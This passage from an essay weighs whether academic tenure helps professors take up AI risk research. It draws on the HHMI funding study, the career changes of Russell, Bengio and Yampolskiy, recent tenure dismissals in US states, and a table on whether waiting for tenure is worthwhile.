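Part of the disagreement is about incentives. Manso argued in a theoretical paper that people explore most when early failure has few consequences for them and long-term success is well rewarded. Tenure protects people who fail but does much less to reward those who succeed. HHMI gave its scientists time to fail but eventually made continued support depend on results. It ended support for about 16% of them at the first review and 28% of those who reached the second, and a strong recent record clearly improved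 the odds of renewal only at the second.

HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they didn't publish more than scientists with NIH grants. The selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway. Biology in the 1990s was also very different from AI now. Still, the HHMI scientists and the prizewinners worked at similar universities with similar tenure systems, so tenure is unlikely to explain the gap between them. A foundation that wants professors to work on long-term AI risk could copy HHMI by funding the person for five years instead of paying for a list of promised results.

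### Professors who took up AI risk

Stuart Russell began teaching at Berkeley in 1986 and co-wrote the standard AI textbook long before he became a prominent voice on AI risk in the 2010s. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he explained his concern mainly by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, a question he had raised in the textbook's first edition in 1995. He founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley in 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

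Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal changed direction even later. He had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, when he began to focus on catastrophic risks in 2023. He has attributed the change to ChatGPT and to worry about the future of his children and grandchild. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors.

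Tenure can't explain why Russell and Bengio changed direction, because thousands of other AI professors had tenure and didn't. It may have made the change easier, but so did their fame, since other universities would have competed to hire either of them if he had lost his job. Both also needed millions of dollars from outside their universities to build a research group on the topic.

Roman Yampolskiy's career is a better test because he was much less famous when he started. He joined the University of Louisville in 2008 and by 2012 had published on how to confine a superintelligent AI, probably before he had tenure. He also worked on biometrics, the automatic identification of people, so his tenure case didn't have to rest on AI risk. Tenure may matter more to him now. He has put the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity at about 99%, far above most researchers' estimates, and a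 professor without tenure might hesitate to say that publicly.

Togelius and Yannakakis, who both have tenure, think it is easiest to rebel when you have nothing to lose, either at the start of a career or after tenure. That fits Yampolskiy's early start on AI risk and Bengio's late one. It also suggests that changing topic is hardest in the years just before a tenure review, when a researcher has the most to lose.

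Professors who wait until after tenure to switch to AI risk research may do worse work as a result. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to show that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This was also true of scientists who switched to COVID-19 during the pandemic, so an urgent topic doesn't remove the penalty. A computer security professor who starts studying backdoors in language models can use most of what they already know, but one who takes up the mathematical theory of agents is almost a beginner.

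### What tenure doesn't protect

A tenured professor can lose every grant and still have a salary, though many American universities pay it for only nine months a year and expect professors to cover the summer from grants. Tenure doesn't oblige reviewers to fund a professor's research. Reviewers may even dislike the work that academic freedom produces. NIH panels gave worse scores to HHMI scientists' applications than to the prizewinners' applications, although the HHMI scientists may have put less effort into applying.

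Computing power is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to study large models. Togelius and Yannakakis give the example of an OpenAI system that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. Training it took nine days on 720 GPUs and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A professor with $50,000 for cloud computing could not afford to run that experiment once, and most experiments don't work the first time.

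Togelius and Yannakakis suggest cheaper work, such as analysing models that companies have released or finding ways to break them. A professor who does this work still depends on what companies choose to release.

Tenure also doesn't protect a professor's students, who have to find jobs. Togelius and Yannakakis note that PhD students need individual projects that lead to several first-author papers within a few years. If a professor puts four students on one risky eight-year project, all four will have to graduate before it ends, and each paper can have only one first author. If the project fails, the professor would keep their job, but the students' prospects could be ruined. This may be why tenure seems to change laboratory fields less than others.

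A professor can reduce the risk to students by keeping the most speculative question for their own research time. Students can then work on parts they can publish even if that question turns out to have no answer. For example, a professor who wants to know whether any test could reliably detect a hidden goal in an AI model might ask one student to compare existing tests and another to build a set of models to try those tests on.

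Tenure doesn't stop colleagues from thinking less of someone. They can't easily fire a professor whose predictions they find absurd, but they can vote against promoting the professor or hiring anyone else in the area, and they can assign the professor more committee work. Good students may also choose another supervisor.

### How secure tenure is now

Several US states have made it easier to dismiss tenured professors. Wisconsin took tenure out of state law in 2015 and left it to the university's regents, whose policy lets them lay off tenured professors when they close a programme for educational or financial reasons. In 2023 the Texas Senate voted to end tenure for new professors. The law that passed kept tenure but listed "unprofessional conduct" that harms the university among the grounds for dismissal. Florida, Ohio and Kentucky now require regular reviews that can lead to a tenured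 professor's dismissal. A 2024 Indiana law requires similar reviews, which also cover whether professors have promoted "intellectual diversity".

A series of dismissals in autumn 2025 showed how much tenure's protection had weakened, according to Times Higher Education's *Spate of firings show how tenure is under threat* (2026). Texas State University fired Thomas Alter, a tenured historian, over remarks at an online socialist conference. A judge temporarily reinstated him, but the university dismissed him again after a hearing. Austin Peay State University in Tennessee fired Darren Michael, a tenured theatre professor, for a social media post after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. It later reinstated him and paid him $500,000.

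Neither case involved AI, and no tenured professor appears to have lost a job for researching AI risk. But both men got into trouble for what they said outside their teaching and research, which shows that this kind of speech is the most dangerous. The pattern is old. When the AAUP wrote its *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, all five cases it had recently investigated involved, at least in part, professors' opinions or political activity outside the university.

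A professor therefore has little to fear from publishing a technical paper on deceptive models. Campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI could be riskier, especially at a public university in a state whose politicians want to attract AI companies. The AAUP holds that a university should not dismiss professors for what they say as citizens unless those statements clearly show they are unfit for the job. But the AAUP can't force a university to comply, and Michael was out of work for months before he reached a settlement.

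Tenured professors can also lose their jobs when a university closes their department. In December 2025 the University of Nebraska's regents voted to eliminate several programmes at its Lincoln campus to save money, including statistics, a field close to machine learning. Most computer science departments are probably too large and popular to be closed. The risk is greater for a professor whose tenure is in a small new unit for AI and society.

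### Is tenure worth waiting for?

Tenure may come too late to help someone who expects AI to advance quickly. If there is a constant chance *h* each year that the time for useful safety research will end, because the important decisions have been made or the harm has been done, the chance that there is still time after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. An assistant professor waits about six years for tenure and a new PhD student about 12.

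| Chance each year that time runs out | Still time after 6 years | Still time after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |

These chances are illustrative, but the decision depends heavily on which one a person expects. At 2% a year, waiting carries a modest risk. At 10%, an assistant professor who puts off safety work until tenure has almost an even chance of starting too late, and a PhD student will probably miss the period altogether. Good results would take longer still. Even with tenure-track jobs and plenty of money, the HHMI scientists began to publish more than similar prizewinners only four or five years after their appointments.

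Defenders of tenure can reply that society will need independent critics however fast AI advances. Somebody has to check whether a company's safety tests work, and its employees may not be free to say so if the tests don't. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. A company can't fire a professor, although it can cut off the professor's access to its models. Togelius and Yannakakis also see an opportunity for academics in research that companies avoid because it would look bad.

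This is a good reason for universities to keep tenure, but a poor reason for a student to delay working on safety. Assistant professors and non-profit researchers can criticise AI companies too, though with less protection. Thousands of professors have already finished the six-year wait for tenure and could start this year. The main drawbacks for them are the time it takes to learn a new subject and the risk of doing weaker work at first.

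A tenured professor moving into AI safety could limit the disruption by starting with a problem close to their current field and working with someone who already knows the safety literature. Current students could stay on the projects they came to do, and the professor could recruit new students for the safety work. If the first two years went badly, the professor would have lost some time and perhaps a grant, while an assistant professor in the same position might be looking for another job.
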